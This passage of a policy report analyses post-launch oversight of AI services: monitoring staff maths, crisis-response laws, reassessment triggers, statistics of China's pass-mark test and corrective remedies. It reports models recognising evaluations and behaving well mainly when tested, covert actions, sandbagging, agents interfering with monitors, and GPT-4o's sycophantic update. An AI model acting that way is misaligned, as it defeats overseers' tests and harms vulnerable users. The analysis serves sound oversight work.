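Allowing local export leaves a large gap. A talking toy could meet this requirement by storing its logs in its own memory, where the maker would see them only if someone connected a cable. The maker would then examine the logs only after something had gone wrong, instead of monitoring them regularly.

A record of an agent's conversations omits the most important part, which is what the agent did. In the earlier example of the supplier's database, the break-in would be visible only in a record of the pages the agent opened, the commands it ran and the accounts it used.

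The European Code calls for signatories to set up ways of tracking and documenting relevant information before a serious incident happens. Information about what led up to an incident is often dispersed, and it may be overwritten by the time the provider hears of the incident. For logging, the Code suggests privacy-preserving techniques and the analysis of metadata, such as times and volumes of use.

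### How many people it takes

Flags are of little use unless someone acts on them. Section 6.5 of the standard and Article 9 of the human-like measures have similar rules on monitoring staff, but neither gives a ratio of staff to users. The standard's note on the duties of these staff mentions following national policy and analysing complaints from third parties, so their work goes beyond reading flagged chats.

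The number of reviewers needed depends on the base rate, which is the share of conversations that contain a real problem. If a service has 1,000,000 conversations a day and 1,000 contain a real problem, a detector with 95% recall finds 950 of them and misses 50. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers therefore receive 10,940 flags a day, of which only 950, or about 9%, are correct.

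At two minutes per flag, the review takes about 365 hours a day. That is 46 people working eight-hour shifts, weekends included, and each real problem they find takes 23 minutes of work. The detector gives poor results here, even though many people would call one with these figures accurate. Harmless conversations outnumber real problems by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones.

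In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows the effect of changing the detector while the service stays the same.

| Detector | True problems found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 365 hours |
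| 99% recall, 1% false alarms | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 366 hours |
| 95% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 950 | 999 | 49% | 65 hours |
| First detector plus a second check | 855 | about 500 | 63% | 45 hours |

Better recall hardly changes the workload, but it matters a great deal to the 40 additional people identified. Reducing false alarms cuts the workload by more than four-fifths. The last row assumes a second classifier that checks only flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true problems and 5% of the false alarms. This saves the most time, but the combined system misses 145 problems instead of 50. The assumed 5% is somewhat optimistic, because the second classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation if the first one did.

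A base rate of one in a thousand is realistic for some serious problems. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of them, the work would take 40,000 hours a week, or the full working time of 1,000 people, even with no false alarms.

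A small service, by contrast, has few flags to review but still needs someone on call all night. At the same rates, a start-up with 1,000 conversations a day would get about eleven flags, which one person could read in 22 minutes, but the one real emergency may come at three in the morning. A rule that only asks for staff in proportion to scale does not account for the need for overnight cover.

Large providers have little choice but to automate most responses and save human reviewers for cases where a mistake would do serious harm. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If a user was only complaining about her job, a notice with a crisis line number mildly annoys her, suspending her account is worse, and phoning her mother late at night is worse still. It makes sense to show the notice on weak evidence but to require much stronger evidence, and usually a human decision, before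 making the call.

### Users in crisis

Article 13 of the Chinese measures requires a graded response. Providers must promptly identify safety risks that users face, while protecting their privacy. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must produce calming content and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows an extreme state that threatens her life or health, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. The same applies if she faces or has suffered a major loss of property, which would cover many victims of fraud. To make this possible, Article 12 has providers collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration.

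Under these rules, "I can't do this any more" should at most prompt a sympathetic reply and a suggestion to talk to someone, because it doesn't clearly show danger. A stated plan to end her life would trigger the call.

The December 2025 draft, in Geopolitechs' translation, required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The final text requires intervention but not a human takeover. Judging by the staffing figures, one possible reason is that every provider, however small, would have needed trained people available around the clock. The provider may now leave the most dangerous conversations to the same model that has been talking to the user, even though that model may have contributed to the crisis.

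The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final Article 13 refers to safety risks instead. The task is less intrusive as worded, but a provider can hardly recognise extreme mood swings without assessing emotions.

According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the state's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) prohibits operating a companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When either is detected, the user must receive a notice referring them to crisis services such as the 988 hotline. As Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*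 points out, the law does not explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm or, apart from the referral, what efforts are reasonable. Operators therefore have to decide for themselves whether a user's message expresses suicidal ideation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services, and operators must publish its details online. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The law also requires them to use "evidence-based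 methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

| | China, Article 13 | California, SB 243 | New York, section 1701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extreme mood swings; clear danger to life or health; major loss of property | Expression of suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Expression of suicidal ideation or self-harm |
| Response | Calming content and encouragement to seek help; direct help in the most serious cases | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services |
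| Contact with family or others | Required in the most serious cases | Not required | Not required |
| Published information | None required by this article | Details of the protocol; yearly number of referrals from July 2027 | None required by this section |

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. The detector in the worked example would trigger 10,940 notices a day for 950 people at risk. A competitor's detector with a tenth of the false alarms would trigger fewer than 2,000 notices and help just as many people. Yet the first company could look more vigilant in the public figures, or its users more troubled. The state would learn much more if operators also had to report the recall and false-alarm rate on a sample labelled by clinicians. The requirement for evidence-based methods may lead companies to run such studies, but they do not have to include the results in the annual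 report.

Xin notes that the Chinese draft, unlike the American laws, involved people the user knows in the response. The argument for contacting family is that a person in danger can easily ignore a hotline number, while a relative can come to the door. But some people confide in a chatbot because they can't confide in their family, and a few are in crisis because of their family. Users who learn that certain words lead to a phone call may also stop using them, and the detector would then lose the signals it depends on. Until there is evidence on which effect is larger, it would be sensible to let adult users name a friend instead of a relative, which the Chinese wording on emergency contacts appears to allow.

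### Looking for patterns across many users

Under the European Code, signatories monitor a model after release mainly to check whether its systemic risks are still acceptable. They gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it causes. If the findings seriously undermine the earlier case for releasing it, they must update the report they gave the AI Office. Continuous monitoring also helps signatories decide when to run new tests.

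The Code gives eleven examples of methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all use. Some operate inside the service, such as user feedback, logging and incident forms. A provider can also look outside the service by searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use its model, paying outsiders who find flaws, or talking regularly with the groups the model affects. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

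This approach suits harms that are invisible in a single conversation. Ten thousand users might each ask for one harmless-looking piece of code, and the provider would learn what they were building only when the malware appeared online. The approach is much less suited to helping one person right away, so a provider could follow this part of the Code well and still have no procedure for the woman with the companion app.

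### What the provider cannot see

If a provider runs its own products on its model, the Code requires it to include them in its monitoring. The Code is less specific about products that other companies build. If the companion app uses another company's model through an API, the model developer can run a probe but may not know that the user is fifteen or that she has written the same thing every night this week. A contract could require the developer to send the app company its risk scores with each reply, and the app company to report confirmed cases back to the developer.

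The developer sees no traffic from downloaded copies of its model, and whoever runs them can leave out the filters. It has to rely mostly on outside evidence, such as forums, malware and user reports. The Code's example of monitoring hidden chains of thought applies only to models whose parameters are not available for download. The Code's safety measures include the option of withholding the parameters at first and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in. This gives the developer some months of evidence from real use before it releases the parameters, a step it can't reverse.

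An agent with enough access may also interfere with the monitoring, which is a good reason to keep the monitor and its records outside the agent's reach.

### Privacy

Better detection usually requires knowing more about the user. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the data protection think tank FPF, warns that operators may need to analyse conversations to find suicidal ideation, and may end up processing and keeping sensitive mental health information. This could conflict with their existing privacy duties.

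In the worked example, reviewers read 9,990 harmless conversations a day, which is 1% of all harmless ones. If these false alarms fell at random, a person who had one conversation a day would have a 26% chance that a stranger read at least one of them within 30 days. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance would be 3%. In reality, though, the false alarms fall repeatedly on people who talk about grief, illness or loneliness, who also have the most to lose if someone reads their messages.

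California's companion law bars identifiers and personal information from the annual reports but doesn't limit how long an operator may keep a flagged conversation. Xin notes that neither California's nor New York's companion law has privacy rules of its own. California has a strong general privacy law to fall back on, while New York has none that covers adults.

China's measures deal with the conflict more directly, although they don't resolve it. Article 16 requires providers to protect conversations with encryption and access controls, let users copy and delete their chat history, and not pass the data to third parties unless the law provides for it or the person concerned agrees. Article 13 provides a legal basis for calling an emergency contact. It is less clear whether an app company may send flagged chats to an outside review firm, or to the model's developer, without asking the user.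 It is also unclear what happens when a user deletes a conversation in which the provider found a crisis, because the provider may need it as a record of its response.

Providers may not train models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information without the user's separate consent, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. The draft would have required consent for all interaction data, which Geopolitechs expected to become "almost impossible to obtain". The final version doesn't apply this requirement to ordinary chats, but a message about suicide is almost certainly sensitive, and such messages are the best material for training a crisis detector. A provider that follows the rule will have to rely on volunteers, invented examples or text from elsewhere. Its detector will probably make more mistakes as a result, exposing more private conversations to reviewers.

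Providers can ease the conflict without giving up detection. Software can score every conversation and immediately discard low scores. The provider can keep the full text of flagged conversations only, and delete it after a short period if the reviewer finds nothing. Reviewers can work without seeing names until they decide that someone needs a call. These steps reduce what the provider holds on most users, but limit what it can learn later. If a new kind of harm comes to light in March, a provider that deleted January's unflagged conversations can't check them to see when the harm began.

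## Repeating risk assessments and tests after launch

Monitoring mostly catches problems after users have encountered them. A provider can catch some of them earlier by repeating its pre-launch assessment when it changes the service. The regimes specify events that trigger a new assessment, and some also set a maximum interval between assessments. None requires a full assessment after every change, which would hardly be practical for a service that changes every week.

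### Triggers in China

Section 5.4 of the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires a provider to have a safety strategy for model updates and to repeat its in-house assessment after important ones. According to the assessment methods in CSET's translation, an assessor checks for a record of that assessment for each important update. The standard doesn't define "important". Switching to a new model surely counts, but the provider of a companion app can also make its character far more flattering by rewriting one sentence of the system prompt, and could argue that this isn't a model update.

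The standard places the assessment after the update. It leaves open whether users may already have the new version by then.

Article 22 of the measures on human-like services has a longer list of triggers for an assessment. City-Yuwa Partners' translation lists a launch, new human-like functions, and reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. It also lists major changes resulting from new technology or a new application, safety risks that may affect national security, the public interest or the like, and other circumstances that the regulators specify. The CAC or one of its provincial branches can also order an assessment by notice.

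The list sets no regular interval for reassessment. An app with 90,000 monthly users and no new functions could go for years without a second assessment, even if those users were becoming more and more attached to it. The flattering rewrite probably wouldn't trigger a new assessment either, unless the regulator treats it as a major change or a risk to the public interest. The regulator can order an assessment by notice, but only if it hears about the problem. It is also unclear whether the user thresholds apply only when a service first crosses them, or each time it crosses them again after dropping below.

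Article 23 lists what the assessment must concentrate on:

- the safety measures in place;
- the handling of training data;
- how the provider recognises users in extreme states, responds and intervenes;
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service;
- protection for groups such as minors and older people;
- the handling of complaints and reports;
- progress in fixing major safety problems that the provider found or the authorities pointed out;
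- any other important matter.

Most of these items concern the provider's procedures, and none has a pass mark. Time spent on the service comes closest to measuring dependence. A provider could describe its crisis procedure at length without reporting the share of crises its detector misses, which would be far more useful to the regulator. The item on fixing earlier problems is the most useful for a running service, because the provider must account for what it did after the last assessment.

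### Triggers and intervals elsewhere

The European Commission's Code of Practice has two levels of reassessment. Signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, an expansion of user access, or the addition of new tools to the model.

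In a full assessment, the provider identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must do this before it puts the model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such grounds can include further training, new tools, new uses, or a serious incident or near miss. The incident may involve a similar model from another company.

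When the provider itself makes a change of this kind, it must finish the full assessment and update its report to the AI Office before offering the changed model. This requirement is stricter than the Chinese standard, but only for changes that materially undermine the earlier case.

For its most capable models, a signatory also sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The signatory must also review the framework at least every 12 months.

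Under the Code, at least 20 business days of evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is nearly a month, so a company that released a materially changed model every month would be evaluating almost continuously. It may reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, but a company under commercial pressure will be inclined to conclude that most parts still apply.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties under SB 53, lets the developer partly decide when to repeat its assessments. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. By the day it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but it decides in its own framework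 which modifications are substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but it doesn't have to include the risk assessments.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. Like New York's rule on internal use, this requirement covers models that the public can't yet use.

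In South Korea, operators of high-performance AI must submit the results of their life-cycle risk management to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice. Under the ministry's draft of September 2025, operators would submit results three months after "confirmation", presumably that the rules cover their system, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. They would submit further results one month after a material change or a new risk, and otherwise every year.

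These intervals may never become binding. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to delay it until a working group had finished reviewing the Act. The alliance also objected to the treatment of companies that modify someone else's model. A company whose "substantial" change brought a model under Article 32 would have to assess the model's whole life cycle, including training it took no part in, and the draft doesn't define "substantial". The alliance wants to limit the company's duty to the risks of its own changes. A company that fine-tunes a model can't inspect the original training data, so this limit is reasonable in that respect. But if the original model was below the threshold, nobody would have to assess it.

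| Regime | Events that trigger a new assessment or report | Longest regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | Important model update or upgrade | None |
| China: human-like interaction measures | New functions, major technical change, user numbers, safety risk, official notice | None |
| EU: Code of Practice | Loss of the grounds for accepting the risk; lighter tests at points the provider chooses | Six months for reports on the most capable models; 12 months for the framework |
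| California: SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | One year for the framework; three months, or another reasonable schedule, for risks from internal use |
| South Korea: draft notice of September 2025 | Material change or new risk | One year |

All five depend on a word such as "important", "major", "material" or "substantial", and the provider is usually the first to decide whether a change fits that description. A cautious provider would run a short automatic test after every change, including changes to the system prompt, and carry out the full assessment if the result was poor. The Code's lighter evaluations are close to this approach.

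### The Chinese test

Of these rules, only the Chinese standard sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers. It describes the test in an appendix of reference methods. The provider builds three banks of questions, and the assessor draws random samples from them.

| Question bank | Smallest size | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | In each check, at least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 listed risks |
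| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The content bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks that concern political content or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 of the required 2,000 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The bank must cover every language and every kind of output the service offers. But the 2,000 is a total across all languages, so a service in ten languages could reach it with 200 questions in each.

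The provider has to update all three banks at least once a month. Updates let it add new slang and recent events, and they make memorised answers less useful to a model. The standard doesn't specify what share of the questions must be new, so a provider that replaced a handful each month could still claim to have updated its banks.

The two refusal tests only make sense together. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the questions it should refuse and very well on the content test, since a polite refusal rarely contains a listed risk. The third bank, which contains questions the model should answer, detects such a model, and the second bank detects one that answers everything.

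The standard defines generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. The content test therefore leaves out the filters between the model and the user. This is sensible because people find ways around filters, and a provider can't use a good filter to get a bad model through the test. But passing the test doesn't show whether the filters work. An app company that uses a model through an API may also never see the unfiltered answers, so it would need the developer's help to run the test properly.

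### What a pass shows

Each sample is only a selection, so luck affects the result. Let *p* be the model's true qualified rate, meaning the share of acceptable answers it would give to an endless supply of similar questions. If the answers are independent of each other, the chance of at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 is

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 900 to 1,000.

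C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 1,000 answers are acceptable. The second column of the table gives this chance for a single check. The third gives the chance of passing both checks if they shared no questions and had no marking errors.

| True qualified rate | Passes one check | Passes two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
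| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

With a bank of only 2,000 questions, two random samples of 1,000 share about 500 questions, so the real odds lie between the two columns. Either way, the test separates a model at 88% from one at 92% very well. It works much less well close to the pass mark, where a model that exactly meets the requirement has only about an even chance of passing a single check.

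The refusal samples are smaller, so chance affects their results more. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse falls short of the standard but still has about a 10% chance of reaching the required 285 refusals out of 300.

These odds apply to one honest attempt. The assessment is in-house, so the company may write the questions, draw the sample and mark the answers itself. The standard doesn't limit how many samples it can draw. With four fresh samples, a model at 89% has a 52% chance of passing a single check at least once, without any improvement. Requiring the provider to keep the results from every sample would remove most of this advantage.

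The fixed pass mark can also miss a decline in a service that is already running. If an update lowers a model's share of acceptable answers from 98% to 92%, the share of unacceptable answers quadruples, from 2% to 8%. The new version still passes 99% of the time. The provider could detect the decline from its test results, since a fall from about 980 acceptable answers to about 920 is much too large to be chance. However, the standard doesn't require it to compare old and new results. The monthly changes to the question bank also make the scores slightly harder to compare, so a careful provider would keep a few hundred questions unchanged and secret for this purpose.

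### Failures that disappear in the average

A single score for all 31 risks can hide a complete failure on one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions cover one risk, a model can fail all 50 and still score at least 90%, as long as it fails no more than 150 of the other questions.

The bank needs only 20 questions, or 1% of its total, on danger to physical or mental health. A model that failed every question on nine risks with 20 questions each, or 9% of the bank, but answered everything else correctly would pass a single check about 95% of the time. Those nine risks could include health, defamation, privacy and the use of a person's likeness.

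Good results are also less reassuring when a risk has few questions. If the bank has 20 questions on a risk, a random sample of half the bank contains about ten of them. A model with a true failure rate of *f* on that risk has a (1 − *f*)¹⁰ chance of answering all ten acceptably, which falls below 5% only when *f* is above 26%. Ten acceptable answers are therefore compatible with a model that gives a dangerous answer to one in four questions about health. For a risk with 50 questions, of which about 25 enter the sample, the threshold is 11%.

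The provider of a companion app could use several hundred of the 870 free questions to test the app's most important risks more thoroughly. But harder questions would probably lower the app's score, and the standard gives no credit for using them.

### From the test bank to real traffic

A qualified rate of 90% doesn't mean that one in ten replies to users is unacceptable. The bank consists of questions about listed risks, while most real users want a recipe or help with a letter. The rate of bad replies in use depends on how often users send risky messages as well as on how the model handles them:

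bad replies = share of risky messages × failure rate on those + share of ordinary messages × failure rate on those.

A hypothetical model fails on 10% of risky messages and 0.01% of ordinary ones. In a writing assistant where 0.5% of messages are risky, it gives about 600 bad replies per million messages. In a companion app where 5% are risky, it gives about 5,100, more than eight times as many, even though the model and its test score are the same. The shares of risky messages in this example are invented, and a provider can learn the real ones only by looking at its own traffic.

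Even this calculation assumes that the model fails as often on a user's risky message as on a risky test question, which is doubtful. Some users are more inventive than the people who wrote the test questions, and they try again when the model refuses. Others never ask a risky question outright. A user might talk to an AI companion every night for a month before mentioning in passing that she has stopped taking her medication. The standard doesn't require the test questions to include long conversations.

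Training can also widen the gap. Section 5.1 of the standard suggests that the provider use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. The standard doesn't require this bank to be separate from the one used to decide whether the model passes. If the two overlap, the model may learn the right answers to particular questions without becoming safer in general. The European Code, by contrast, lists keeping test data out of training as one sign of a sound evaluation.

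The Code also requires "external validity", which means a result must be a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider can support this by recording how the test setting differs from real use and by testing in varied settings. Evaluators must use tools and surrounding software that at least match those the provider expects people to use with the model. For each relevant evaluation, the provider gives the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that the office can judge whether the test resembles real use. Later developments that materially undermine an evaluation's external validity are, on their own, grounds for updating the report.

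None of this applies to small providers, but they could do something similar at low cost. Before an update, the provider of a companion app could run the new version on a few hundred real conversations from users who have agreed to it, and have people compare the new replies with the old ones. This would test the whole service on the subjects its users raise. It wouldn't show how users respond to the new replies, because the conversations are recorded.

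A public body could also test the service. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, recommends that South Korea drop the computing threshold in Article 32, because computing power is a poor predictor of risk. It also recommends that the country's AI Safety Research Institute test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. Outside testers would have no reason to keep redrawing the test sample until the service passed. But they would need access to the service as users receive it, and an annual test would miss most updates.

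### When the model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model treats a question the same way whether it comes from a test or a user. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues examined part of this assumption in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. The models were better at spotting tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat.

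Some models appear to behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, researchers trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. In tests, the rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it didn't. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models noticing the tests.

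Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer models are more capable in most respects, and they are probably no worse at telling a test from a user. It is much less certain how much this would affect results on a question bank like the Chinese one, since the second study dealt with deception, not forbidden content.

Even a moderate effect could turn a failure into a pass. Imagine a model that gives acceptable answers to 95% of risky questions when it suspects a test and to 80% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the bank as a test, its qualified rate is

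0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%,

and it passes a single check 99% of the time. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, its rate on the same questions from users is about 81%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 92% more precisely.

A bank of short, unconnected questions, each inviting some offence, is probably quite easy for a model to recognise as a test. Testers can hide the same questions in ordinary conversations and compare the two sets of answers. A large difference would suggest that the official score is too high. Testers can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the prompt as a possible test, although the reasoning may not show this.

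The European Code counts a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms as an example of deception, and it requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. They must also tell the AI Office about the limits of their safety measures, for instance if training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes such behaviour harder to find later. The Chinese standard has no comparable check, so a provider could pass its test every month with a model that behaves safely mainly when it detects the test.

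## Correcting a deviation: filters, rollback, retraining and suspension

A provider that finds its AI companion flattering lonely users can add an instruction to the system prompt within the hour or retrain the model over a couple of months. The instruction may not stop the flattery, and retraining alone would leave those users exposed to it in the meantime. A sensible provider will make a quick fix first and a more thorough one afterwards. Laws differ in how much of either they require.

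### What the Chinese rules require

Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires the provider to stop and remove illegal content, and then to correct the fault by means such as further training. In AGORA's English text, "promptly" seems to apply only to the stopping and removal, and the correction has no deadline.

An earlier draft of China's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, dated 11 April 2023, did set a deadline for correcting the model (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Article 15 required a provider to filter the offending content and, within three months, use training or similar methods to prevent the model from generating it again. The duty covered anything that broke the proposed rules, including false statements, whether users reported it or the provider found it.

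The law firm Han Kun (2023) doubted that companies could manage this, because it is hard to trace the source of an offending answer and to retrain the model so that the answer does not return. A language model generates each answer from a huge number of parameters that also produce harmless answers, rather than storing answers as separate entries that an engineer could delete.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) confirms that the regulators dropped the three-month limit from the final text. PwC China (2023) attributes this to the technical difficulty of retraining a model in a short time. The regulators set no other deadline, but they added a duty to report the content to the authorities. The authorities therefore have no fixed deadline to enforce, but they should at least learn of the fault and can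 ask what the provider has done about it.

The draft treated filtering as a temporary measure and required the provider to fix the model itself. Under the final text, a provider could argue that filtering is a sufficient correction, because training is only an example of the measures it may take. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 weakens that argument for providers that need to meet it, because its qualified rate measures the model's output before any filtering.

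Section 5.3 of the standard also requires providers to have emergency management measures for the model and to improve it through "targeted fine-tuning of instructions, reinforcement learning, and other methods", in CSET's translation. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The section doesn't specify what the emergency measures must contain. A useful plan would at least name who may switch off a feature at night without approval.

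Section 6.6 also requires backups and recovery strategies for data, models and tools. Their stated purpose is to keep the business running, but a provider also needs a saved copy of an earlier model to undo a bad update.

When the problem is a user rather than the model, Article 14 lets the provider choose a proportionate response. The provider can warn users who break the law, limit their functions, or suspend or end their service, and it must keep records and report to the authorities. The draft had required suspension or termination in every case, even for users who had only violated business ethics or "social virtue".

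Article 24 of the 2026 measures for human-like interaction services requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to take steps such as restricting functions or stopping the service to users, and to keep the relevant records, according to City-Yuwa Partners' translation. The article doesn't define "major" and, unlike Article 14, contains no duty to report. A companion that gives illegal advice on suicide methods would probably fall under both articles, so the provider would still have to report it.

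Stopping a companion service can also hurt the people the measures are meant to protect. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may be distressed when it disappears. Article 20 requires providers to tell users before they stop a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they can't give advance notice. For many faults, restricting functions would be kinder, for example by turning off the character's romantic mode while keeping ordinary conversation and crisis referrals.

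### Corrective measures in Europe

Under the European Code of Practice, a signatory that judges a model's systemic risks to be no longer acceptable must bring them back to an acceptable level before it goes on. It can restrict access to the model, withdraw or recall it, or add safeguards, and must then assess the risks again. The safeguards can be filters or further training, and the Code does not rank them or set a deadline for each.

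The Code requires none of this when a fault leaves the systemic risks acceptable, so it would rarely force a provider to correct ordinary flattery. The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The EU has postponed the chapter containing this article, so it will not apply to systems such as recruitment tools before December 2027.

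### The remedies in order of speed

The times in the table are rough estimates, except those for a system prompt change and a rollback, which OpenAI has documented in one case. The last remedy, switching off a feature, is out of order because a provider can usually do it as fast as it can block a phrase. Providers tend to leave it until last because it loses them the most business.

| Remedy | What it fixes | Time | What it can break | Evidence that it worked |
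|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase or a user | A known wording or a known abuser | Minutes | Harmless uses of the same words; accounts suspended by mistake | Reworded versions fail too, and harmless questions still get answers |
| Change the system prompt | Tone and habits across the service | Minutes to hours | Answers on unrelated subjects | Better replies when the provider replays the same conversations |
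| Tighten a classifier | A kind of content that takes many wordings | Minutes for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Harmless requests | Recall and false-alarm rate on labelled examples |
| Return to an earlier model | Faults that arrived with an update | About a day | Improvements made since then | Tests on which the two versions differ |
| Retrain the model | The model's own tendency to misbehave | Weeks or months | Almost any other behaviour | Tests unlike the training examples |
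| Withdraw the feature or service | Everything it does, while it is off | Minutes to hours | Whatever users relied on it for | Attempts through every app, website and API fail |

Blocking a phrase works best when the fault has a fixed form, such as a paragraph that users copy from a forum to get past the safeguards. After each addition to the blocklist, the provider can check what else it has blocked by running the standard's bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse. Suspending a user helps only until that person opens another account.

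An app company can change the system prompt without the model developer's help, so this is the most useful quick remedy for a small provider. But the model may still follow patterns it learned in training. A companion chatbot told to disagree more may do so in its first few replies but revert after an hour, so the provider should include long conversations in its tests. It should also check for overcorrection, since a chatbot told not to agree too readily could become cold towards a user in crisis.

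The provider can lower a classifier's threshold immediately, but this causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, a service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 contain a real problem. If a lower threshold raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the classifier catches 40 more problems a day but also stops 19,980 more harmless conversations, about 500 for each extra problem caught. That may be acceptable if the classifier detects instructions for building a weapon, but probably not if it detects flattery.

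Returning to an earlier model is the most reliable of the quick remedies if the fault arose after that model was saved. Rollback also restores the older model's faults, including any that the update had corrected. An app company that rents its model can go back only if the developer still offers the old version. On phones and toys, the maker depends on users to install the replacement. A developer that has released a model for download can't recall the copies people already have.

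Retraining is slow because the developer has to collect examples of the fault, write or choose better answers, train the model, and test everything else the training might have disturbed. Withdrawal needs none of this work and can be temporary, like OpenAI's pause after the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Quick remedies matter even when they are imperfect. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 faulty conversations a day and retraining takes 60 days. A provider that only retrains will have 60,000 faulty conversations before the fault is corrected. If it also changes the system prompt on the first day and this prevents 60% of them, the number falls to 24,000. If it can return to an earlier model without the fault within a day, the number is about 1,000, and the retraining becomes less urgent.

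### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI went through several of these steps in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

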